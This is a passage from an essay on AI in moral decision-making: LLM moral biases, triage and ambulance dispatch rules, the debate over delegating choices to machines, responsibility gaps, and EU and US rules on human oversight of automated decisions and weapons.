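Affiliation focus is the most troubling of the four attributes. If it is set high, software could put a lightly wounded soldier from the medic's own unit ahead of a badly wounded stranger. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows medics to prioritize the wounded, including enemy soldiers, only for urgent medical reasons. Software that copied a medic's loyalty to her unit could therefore recommend breaking the law.

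Measuring this preference is still worthwhile. Some medics presumably favour their own unit already, and nobody can inspect the preference in a medic's head. An army could inspect a software setting, fix it at zero for everyone and check the recommendations. But a setting is also easy to copy, so a biased default could affect every casualty in a campaign rather than just one medic's patients.

Competent medics may reasonably disagree about whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current one, so matching the software to the medic's preference seems harmless enough. That reasoning does not extend to putting one's own unit first, even if many medics do so.

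### How language models judge without steering

Most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice do not set any attributes, so they get its default judgements. Early tests suggested these were fairly ordinary. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave four models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. Like people, the models generally favoured saving more lives and saving humans over pets, but their preferences tended to be more extreme.

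Such results depend heavily on how the cases are presented. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's answers. They concluded that earlier findings about LLMs' moral judgements could not be upheld. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine LLMs on dilemmas involving legally protected characteristics and found biases in all nine, but the preferences varied with the model and the dilemma.

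People share some of machines' sensitivity to wording. They are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several if the harm is impersonal, such as diverting a runaway trolley, than if they must push someone to his death. *A moral Turing test* found the same pattern in two early OpenAI models. A fair test of LLMs therefore has to compare them with people.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared the moral choices of LLMs and people in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that they gave four LLMs and 285 Americans 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models were more altruistic than the people. In the dilemmas, they also had a stronger preference for doing nothing, even when acting would help more people.

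The models also tended to answer "no", which people did not. For example, a model may answer no when a doctor asks whether to move a patient to the free bed, and also when the move is already planned and she asks whether to cancel it. The patient then gets the bed only in the second case. Both tendencies reappeared when the researchers reworded the dilemmas and when they used everyday problems from an internet forum.

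The biases probably come from the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful chatbot. A chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without that training did not. People who rate chatbot answers one at a time cannot notice that two of them conflict.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, some of them newer, on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and a friend can end its suffering. One question is whether to ask the friend to do it, and the other is whether to stop the friend, who is about to do it. A model that answers no to both has chosen inaction twice, although the deer lives on in pain in one case and dies quickly in the other.

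The rate of double refusals ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-4o to 55 per cent for a small Google model. It was 18 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.3. Grok also answered yes to both questions in 15 per cent of pairs, so its answers contradicted each other more often than Claude's did.

These rates are higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers selected dilemmas on which moral theories conflict. On a random sample from the full pool, Claude's rate was 8 per cent. No people took the test, so it cannot show whether the newer models are worse than humans. Since inaction always corresponded to "no", the test also cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a habit of answering no.

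Lee and colleagues also tried different instructions on eight of the models. The averages were:

| Instruction | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a general principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the reverse situation, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

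Reasoning made the models more consistent when it came before any answer and less consistent when it came after one, perhaps because the models then produced arguments for their first answer. Even with the best instruction, more than a quarter of the pairs were inconsistent. A user can easily check for this by asking the question both ways round, and a contradiction is a good reason to ignore both answers.

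A model may also decline to answer. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* found that ChatGPT and Claude sometimes replied that an AI has no moral preferences and had to be asked again for a choice. A test that requires an answer therefore shows what a model chooses when told to choose, which is not always what an ordinary user would get.

### How people take moral advice from AI

In 2025 Simon Myers and Jim Everett reported experiments in which people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. People also trusted both kinds of adviser less if they gave utilitarian advice, particularly advice to harm one person to save others. Even participants who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with the AI more in future than with a human adviser.

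These findings suggest that people could distrust a hospital system that recommends saving the most lives, both because it is a machine and because its advice is utilitarian. Neither reason shows that the recommendation is wrong. A less trusted system may still give better advice, and the same is true of a system that a medic in the DARPA experiment did not favour.

People seem less wary when they judge the advice itself. Maier told Dolan about a study in which people rated an LLM's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. In a 2024 experiment by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, people who did not know the source also rated an LLM's moral explanations above those written by humans. LLMs write fluently and at whatever length seems to suit the question, which may explain some of their advantage. A well-written answer can still change depending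 on whether the question is about moving a patient or cancelling the move.

An earlier experiment suggests that biased advice can change what people decide, which Cheung and colleagues did not test. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl showed people advice from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The advice shifted people's judgements in the direction it recommended, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most of them believed they would have made the same judgement without it. A hospital that wants to know whether software is changing its doctors' moral decisions should therefore compare those decisions with the decisions of doctors who did not see the advice, because doctors may not notice the change themselves.

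## Should a machine make moral choices or only inform them?

A machine that only gives advice can still influence a doctor's moral choices. Some writers would let machines make certain moral choices themselves. Much of this debate concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one, but most of the arguments also apply to allocating hospital beds and ambulances.

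### The case for delegation

The argument for handing over moral choices goes roughly like this:

1. People under pressure judge inconsistently and favour some people over others.
2. A machine can apply a rule in the same way every time, and people can debate the rule beforehand and audit the results.
3. In some emergencies, nobody has time to deliberate.
4. Therefore, in those emergencies, a machine should choose by a rule agreed in advance.

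*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* supports the first premise with a US Army medical survey from the Iraq War. The paper describes as "staggering" the number of war crimes that troops admitted, or had seen and not reported, and argues that a robot only has to behave better than the average soldier. That is a fair standard, but evidence that people behave badly does not show that a machine would behave better. LLMs can also contradict themselves when a moral question is reversed, so the premise supports using a fixed rule much more than asking a chatbot.

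The second premise depends on somebody checking the rule. In early 2021, the German state of Bavaria used an algorithm to assign vaccination appointments to people aged 80 or over and to younger people at high risk, such as medical staff. Lünich and Kieslich (2021), in *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations?*, explain that the algorithm favoured older people but gave everyone under 80 a random age between 80 and 100. If those ages were whole numbers, a younger person had a 95 per cent chance of ranking above a real 80-year-old and a 48 per cent chance of ranking above a 90-year-old. Few 80-year-olds got appointments, and staff had to contact them manually.

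Anyone who had tested the Bavarian rule on a few invented patients could have found this mistake. Correcting one line would then have fixed it for the whole state, which is much easier than correcting hundreds of biased receptionists. People can therefore find and correct mistakes in a written rule, as the premise holds, but the Bavarian case shows that they may not do so until complaints arrive.

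Debating a rule also doesn't make everyone accept the results. Lünich and Kieslich surveyed 1,602 Germans about a decision, made by either people or an algorithm, to prioritise either teachers or prisoners for vaccines. Respondents considered the decision less legitimate if it favoured a group they would not have put first, and this effect did not differ detectably between human and algorithmic decisions.

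The third premise is true of a ship's crew with a minute before a missile arrives. But a shortage of time is a reason to choose a rule beforehand, and a person can apply that rule too, as doctors did with the three-question tree for chest pain. A machine is needed only if the rule uses more data than a person can handle in the time available.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a rule's mistakes in unusual cases do less harm than people's inconsistency in ordinary ones. That may well be true of a service that handles thousands of similar cases, but it is much less likely for a decision that comes up once a decade.

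MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, takes the case for delegation much further by defending letting machines formulate the law as well as administer and enforce it. He argues that the values behind the rule of law require automation. This is reasonable for administering laws, which exist partly to ensure equal treatment, but much weaker for formulating them, because the second premise relied on people debating the rule.

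### Does a machine need moral reasons?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object that a machine cannot act for moral reasons, even if its decisions are as good as a person's. They compare such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who might attack only legitimate targets but is not moved by the moral reasons for sparing everybody else. Most people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers. Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations can outweigh this objection, for example if machines made far fewer mistakes than people.

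Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either. They may act out of hatred or revenge, whereas a machine cannot act for a wrong reason. Young concludes that the objection favours only ideal soldiers over machines. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the original argument unsound.

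Another reply is that the reasons belong to the people who set the machine's task. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) points out that such weapons "inherit their goals from us". On this view, software that ranks patients for a lung transplant acts only for the reasons of the committee that chose the weights.

The objection that a machine cannot choose for the right reasons works best as a tie-breaker, favouring a doctor over a machine that would save equally many patients. If the machine would save ten more patients each year, it would be hard to justify to those ten that they should die so that a person could make the choice.

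### Can moral judgement be written as rules?

Purves and colleagues also argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules. Even John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote in 1863 that no rule of conduct could be free of exceptions. For example, a hospital might have a rule that an empty bed goes to the sickest patient. The rule works well in most cases, but it fails when that patient asks to go home to die.

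The best reply is that a machine does not need all of morality to do one job. A program that allocates hospital beds can follow a short rule and pass unusual requests to a nurse, if it can recognise them. Another reply is that modern software learns from examples and may pick up exceptions that nobody has written down. This is an advantage, but it undermines the case for delegation, which assumes that people can debate the rules beforehand. They can't debate a rule that nobody has stated. The more a system relies on learned judgement, the harder it is to argue that it applies rules the public agreed to.

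AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that generally intelligent machines will have to make their own moral judgements if they are to be good, and that researchers have barely begun to study the questions this raises. A hospital can avoid most of those questions by giving its software a narrow task.

### One view for everyone

Reasonable people disagree about whether age or waiting time should affect who gets an ambulance first, so a system that decides for everyone imposes one view on people who reject it. But a service with one pool of ambulances has to rank its patients somehow. Without a shared rule, the ranking depends on who is on shift, and callers who disagree with that person's values have even less chance to object.

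The objection is more serious when one company supplies hundreds of hospitals with the same default setting, because people can no longer compare the results of different rules. The remedy is to let each public authority set and publish its own weights. Some people will still live under a rule they dislike, as they do with most laws.

### Losing moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that moral skills need practice, and that people may lose them if machines take over the situations in which they practise. Her examples include automated weapons and robots that care for people. Bainbridge had a similar worry about industrial operators. Suppose a nurse makes 200 choices between patients each year, and software takes over the 190 most routine. She still has to make the ten hardest, but with a twentieth of the practice she had before.

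There is little evidence for this. The Polish colonoscopy study is the closest of those described earlier, but it measured how well doctors found growths, which is a different kind of skill. Vallor herself thought that technology could also strengthen moral skills. A hospital could have staff discuss invented cases, or decide some real ones before they see the software's choice. The objection also tends to leave out the risk of practising on real patients, who are worse off if the nurse chooses worse than the software would.

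### Being owed a human decision

The last objection is that people deserve a decision from someone who can answer to them. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suggest that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so using one to kill people disrespects them. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* adds that a human can feel compassion and choose not to kill even when killing would be permissible.

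MacIntosh replies that a weapon needs meaningful moral control, which need not come from a human at the last moment. The argument from mercy is also weaker for ambulances than for weapons, because a dispatcher who takes pity on one caller sends her a crew that another caller needed, while a soldier who holds his fire may harm nobody.

A rejected patient can reasonably ask for an explanation and a chance to have a mistake corrected. A dispatcher who approves the software's ranking without understanding it gives her neither. An official who helped write the rule can explain it, and a doctor with the power to reopen the case can correct a mistake. So a service can meet much of this objection without having a person make every choice, but only if patients can reach somebody with the authority to change the outcome. Some people will still feel, correctly, that nobody considered them as individuals.

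### Advisers, questioners and predictors

Several proposals leave the decision to the user. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu described an "artificial moral advisor" that would gather the relevant facts and recommend whatever best fits the values the user has given it. Someone who wants to reduce animal suffering, for example, could ask which of two meals to buy without researching the farms herself. The advisor is modelled on the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, who is fully informed, impartial and consistent, but it starts from the user's own principles.

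Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that such an adviser leaves the user too passive. She states her values once and then receives answers, so her moral reasoning need not improve. Like triage software matched to an individual medic, the adviser would also repeat the user's prejudices and could give two dispatchers opposite advice about the same callers.

Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant instead. It would mainly ask questions, such as what the user means by "fair" or whether she would accept the same argument in another case, but it would also supply facts and point out errors in logic. It would not start from any set of values or give a verdict. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, recommends a similar approach for AI tools in general. He calls it "pre-conclusive" because the person reaches the conclusion. He fears that otherwise people will defer to AI more and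 more as they face faster change and AI whose reasoning they cannot follow.

Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels argued in 2023 that people need more than one questioner. They proposed several AI mentors, each trained in a different moral tradition, so that the user meets real disagreement. A single assistant can also steer people through its choice of questions. If it asks a doctor about a patient's children but never about the patient's age, it suggests what matters without recommending anything. Time is a more obvious limitation, since a dispatcher with 90 seconds cannot hold a Socratic dialogue, though a committee that spends months writing the dispatcher's rules could.

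When a patient is unconscious, doctors need to know what she would have wanted. Relatives usually speak for her, but a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that representatives predicted patients' wishes correctly only 68 per cent of the time. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, an LLM trained on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social-media posts, and on her medical records.

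An earlier proposal would have predicted a patient's choice from statistics about similar people. Nathaniel Sharadin criticised it in 2018 for treating bare statistics as evidence about an individual. If 80 per cent of women her age would refuse a ventilator, that describes the group but is little evidence of her own reasons. Earp's version answers part of this criticism by using the patient's own words. But her emails may never mention ventilators, and what she wrote when healthy may not match what she would want when ill. Researchers can test such a predictor on people who are able to answer, but they cannot confirm a prediction with a patient who is unconscious.

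Software that predicts a patient's treatment wishes informs a moral choice if relatives treat its output as evidence, and makes the choice if the hospital follows it without consulting them. The first use seems much easier to defend. A son who believes his mother would want every treatment might reconsider if the software found three emails in which she had said the opposite, and he could read those emails himself.

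### Deciding beforehand

Besides informing a moral choice or making it, a machine can apply a choice that people have made in advance. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) offers a framework for this arrangement. A first-order decision is an ordinary choice, such as which patient gets the next ambulance. A second-order decision is a choice of strategy for avoiding such choices or making them easier. The strategies differ in how much work they require beforehand and how much they leave for the moment of choice.

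| Strategy | Work beforehand | Work at the moment | In an ambulance service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | High | Low | Software always sends crews in a fixed order |
| Presumption | High | Low, unless someone challenges it | Software uses that order unless a dispatcher gives a strong reason not to |
| Standard | Medium | Medium | Dispatchers send crews "where they are most needed" |
| Delegation | Low | High, for whoever receives the task | A dispatcher or an LLM decides without a rule |
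| Small steps | Low | Low | The service settles one kind of case and leaves the rest open |
| Picking | Low | Low | The service draws lots |

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit suggest choosing the strategy that minimizes the combined burden of making decisions and harm from mistakes. If a committee spends a total of 200 person-hours on a rule that saves a dispatcher two minutes per choice, the service recovers that time after 6,000 choices, or 60 days at 100 choices a day. Rules are therefore most useful when similar decisions come up often. They also help when staff change frequently or the public needs to know in advance what to expect.

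The drawback of rules is that they cover some cases they should not and miss others they should. A ban on dogs in restaurants, for instance, would keep out a police officer's bomb-sniffing dog. A presumption can handle such cases because it allows for reasons nobody listed in advance.

A presumption also differs from a rule with a list of exceptions. Suppose an ambulance crew is told to resuscitate a patient unless he has refused it, and nobody knows whether he has. If refusal is an exception to a rule, the crew can't tell whether the rule applies, so they have no justification for either acting or waiting. If the instruction is a presumption, they start at once and stop if somebody produces a refusal. Software that must act on incomplete data should therefore have presumptions, and people have to decide beforehand which mistake they would rather risk.

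These distinctions also separate two arrangements that people often call "letting the machine decide". Software that applies a published ranking follows a rule people made, whereas an LLM that reads the calls and chooses for itself is a delegate, like a trusted friend or a government agency. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit warn that delegation can be an abdication of responsibility, for instance when legislators leave value judgements to experts. Delegating to an LLM without a rule is open to the same criticism, and most of the arguments for delegation above do not support it.

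Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, count even following an AI's advice as delegation. They add a third level of decision, which sets the goals and options. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI for the shortest path. The answer is correct, but the path has no shelter, and a storm catches him. A good adviser would have asked whether he cared more about distance or safety. An ambulance service must answer the same kind of question before it can write a useful rule.

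### Ten calls and six crews

Suppose an ambulance service has ten callers waiting and six free crews, all about equally far from every caller. Any caller who does not get a crew now will get one in 20 minutes. For each call, software estimates how many percentage points sending a crew now would add to the chance of survival.

| Call | Gain from going now |
|---|---|
| Choking child | 40 |
| Cardiac arrest | 15 |
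| Severe asthma attack | 10 |
| Car crash, two people badly hurt | 8 (4 for each person) |
| Drug overdose | 7 |
| Stroke | 5 |
| Chest pain | 4 |
| Suspected sepsis | 3 |
| Broken hip, already waiting 75 minutes | 1 |
| Cut hand | 0 |

The service agreed on its rule after a public consultation. Crews go where they improve survival the most, counting everyone at the scene. Age and blame do not matter. However, one crew goes to whoever has waited longest, if the wait is more than an hour. The software therefore sends crews to the first five calls and to the patient with the broken hip, while the stroke patient has to wait.

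People made several moral choices when they wrote this rule:

- **Waiting.** Without the promise to people who have waited an hour, the sixth crew would go to the stroke patient and the total gain would be 85 points instead of 81. In situations like this one, the promise costs about one extra death in every 25.
- **Numbers.** If the crash counted as one patient with a gain of 4, it would lose its crew to the stroke patient.
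- **Blame.** A service that gave lower priority to people who had caused their own emergency might leave the overdose patient waiting.
- **Survival only.** A stroke patient who survives may be left paralysed by the delay, but the rule gives no weight to that.
- **Reserves.** Sending all six crews leaves none for a cardiac arrest two minutes later.

The software makes none of the moral choices, although its survival estimates could be wrong. It calculates in less than a second, and the dispatcher does not have to weigh a child against a man with a stopped heart while both families are on the phone.

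Some moral choices remain for the dispatcher. When a caller with chest pain refuses an ambulance but his wife begs for one, the dispatcher has to decide whether to send it. Another caller may sound afraid to speak, and she has to decide whether to press him for details when answering might put him in danger. She also has to decide what to tell a stroke patient's daughter, who might drive him to hospital herself if she knew no crew would arrive for 20 minutes.

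Suppose a seventh ambulance breaks down on its way to hospital with a bleeding patient on board. Another crew would raise his chance of survival by 6 points. The software treats him as an eleventh caller and leaves him waiting, because the overdose patient's gain is 7. But the service may owe him more than it owes a new caller, because it has already taken charge of him and he may have given up other ways of reaching hospital when the ambulance came. Nobody considered this when writing the rule, and better survival estimates would not settle it.

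Under a strict rule, he waits. If the ranking is a presumption, the dispatcher can send him the overdose patient's crew, which lowers expected survival by one point, and record her reason. She can do this only if she notices the problem, so the software should alert her when a call does not match any type considered by the people who wrote the rule. It also needs a default in case she is busy, such as following the ranking if she doesn't answer within 30 seconds. Choosing this default is another moral decision for the people who write the rule.

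If dispatchers depart from the ranking every time a caller sounds desperate, the service will again depend on who is on shift. A committee could review each exception within a week. After an ambulance breaks down with a patient on board, for example, it could decide whether such patients should have priority in future, and the software would then have a rule to apply the next time. Judges in England and America have long developed the law by this small-steps strategy.

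## Who is responsible when a person approves a machine's recommendation?

Responsibility for a mistake is harder to assign when a dispatcher followed the software's recommendation than when she overruled it and can explain her reasons to the review committee. Suppose the software misclassifies a caller's description of a stroke and ranks the patient last. The dispatcher approves the ranking in a few seconds, and the patient dies. She made the final decision, but the developers introduced the error, and the managers who bought the software gave her no time to find it.

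### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If it changes its own behaviour as it learns, its makers and operators can no longer predict and control it, so blaming them would be unfair. Society could give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept the gap.

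Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considered who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. The programmers built it to choose its own targets, and may have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong one. The commander ordered its use but did not choose what it attacked. The machine selected the target, but punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong because somebody must be responsible for killing in war.

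The usual answer is that designers and commanders remain responsible for the risks they took. A hospital that installs software with a known error rate of 10 per cent has accepted those errors, even if nobody can predict which patients they will affect. This argument works well for errors that people knew about or should have tested for, but less well for failures that no reasonable test would have revealed. When a bridge fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, however, people call it an accident.

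*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's idea of a machine that makes real decisions but is not responsible for them is incoherent. Either the machine is a real agent and can be blamed, or its "decisions" belong to the people who made it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. This would give a general a strong reason to demand thorough testing, but a person can agree to take the blame without deserving it.

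Decision-support systems can still leave a responsibility gap when the person who approves each recommendation cannot predict or check the software. She is in much the same position as Sparrow's commander, and her signature shows whom to blame without giving her any more control.

### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how operators take the blame for failures they could not fully control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

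One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane eventually tilted so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them.

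The rules also put the blame on pilots. Under US regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly under the standard.

The pilots did make serious errors, and Elish does not claim otherwise. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea and studied mainly press coverage, so the cases do not show how often operators are blamed unfairly. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while showing technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had found the manufacturer at fault,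 and the press blamed the computer. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident gets immediate publicity and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software misclassified her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Police said she had been streaming a television show, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had assigned her to monitor a system that rarely required intervention, which people do badly even when they are trying.

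### What meaningful human control requires

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", but for years nobody defined it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions, both of which a system must meet.

The first requirement, tracking, is that the system, including its operators, must respond to the relevant moral reasons and to the facts on which they depend. If the presence of children is a reason not to attack a building, the system must detect any children there and change its behaviour. Good results are not enough to show that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that correctly told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

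The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so there is a responsibility gap.

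Someone other than the person who pressed the button may be responsible for the outcome. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. A pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty in an emergency. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a crash that he could no longer prevent. If he could not have known, responsibility moves back to the designers, inspectors or managers. The designers also have a duty to make such checks possible.

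### Twenty seconds per case

These conditions can be applied to the Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, mainly checking that the target was a man. The supposed reason for attacking was the man's membership in an armed group, but the officer's check tracked only his sex, much as the wolf detector tracked snow. Only Lavender could have tracked membership, and by the officers' account it was wrong about one person in ten. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how much reliability is enough, but it should surely be high when a mistake kills someone.

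The officer also did little to satisfy the tracing condition. He may have known the average error rate and expected people to hold him responsible, but he could not tell why the software had marked a particular man. A commander who knew the error rate and still allowed 20-second checks would come closer to satisfying it. The commander would then bear most of the responsibility, though the officer could still be at fault for not reporting that the checks were meaningless, if he had a realistic chance to do so.

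If the commander understood the errors and accepted them, the system might count as under meaningful human control, because its behaviour reflected his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of conclusion. In their example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and he is plainly guilty because he was in control. Their conditions help identify who is responsible for an attack, but meeting them does not make the attack right.

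In twenty seconds, a nurse can see that the software has recommended penicillin for a patient with a serious penicillin allergy, but she cannot reconsider whether he has sepsis. A hospital therefore has to decide which facts should be able to change the decision, and then measure how long it takes to check them.

### What European law requires

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if these affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

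Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would be easy to avoid if one click counted as a human decision. European regulators' guidance therefore requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result, and routine approval is not enough. If the approver has 20 seconds and never rejects anything, Article 22 probably still applies.

The Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders nearly always refused applicants with poor scores. The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is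 itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain its score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the score worked.

The ruling dealt only with credit, but the same reasoning might apply to a hospital's risk score if doctors almost always follow it. That reasoning would be hard to apply to an alert that staff override 90 per cent of the time. How staff use the output therefore matters more than whether the hospital calls it advice.

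Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, interpreting and overriding their output, and stopping them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

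Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still made more mistakes when ChatGPT's advice was faulty. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also sets no minimum time for a review. An approver could be trained in automation bias and able to override the system, but have 200 cases to review in a morning. A court might decide that such oversight is not effective, but no court will be able to rule on this for some time.

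Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes software that prioritises emergency calls or emergency patients. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

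### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 American government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, meaning that no fixed level of human judgment applies to every situation.

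The flexibility has a purpose, because a ship's crew under attack has less time for judgement than staff planning a strike on a building. But Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping the original's ambiguity. Without a minimum standard, it is hard to prove that 20 seconds is too short. Britain's phrase, "meaningful human control", sounds stricter, but according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy would achieve it through "context-appropriate human involvement".

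The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it is debatable how far it applies to software such as Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire at them.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be level six or higher on the ten-level scale of automation, where the machine proceeds if the person does nothing. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

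In early June, President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The deadline fell around early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive, so the 2023 version still seems to be in force.

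Congress may put the Pentagon's existing requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill from June 2026 that includes this requirement and another for "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A law would be harder for the Pentagon to change than its own directive, but unless Congress defines "appropriate", people would still disagree about whether a 20-second approval meets the requirement.

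### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Many governments have rules that require human oversight of algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the checking the policies assign to them. Second, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. Agencies and software companies can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

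Green proposes that institutions, rather than individual reviewers, should be the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review both, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

An agency could test a reviewer by secretly adding to her queue 50 recommendations it knows are wrong, and stopping any she approves from taking effect. If she catches five, she has detected 10 per cent of the errors in the test, and her true detection rate is unlikely to be above about 22 per cent. If the agency had counted on her to catch most errors, it would have to give her more time or better information, or find another safeguard.

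Green's first claim is too strong if it means that people never oversee algorithms well. In Dane County, judges made fewer errors than the algorithm would have made alone, at least when researchers counted needless bail and wrong releases equally. This result is also a good reason to test each arrangement. But if the algorithm is much better than current practice, people will be harmed while the agency gathers evidence, so an urgent case might justify a limited trial first.

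### Appeals and explanations

The best reply to Green is that a human decision-maker can also explain decisions and hear appeals. In February 2025 the Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile-phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an understandable account of how her data had led to the result, not just a complex formula.

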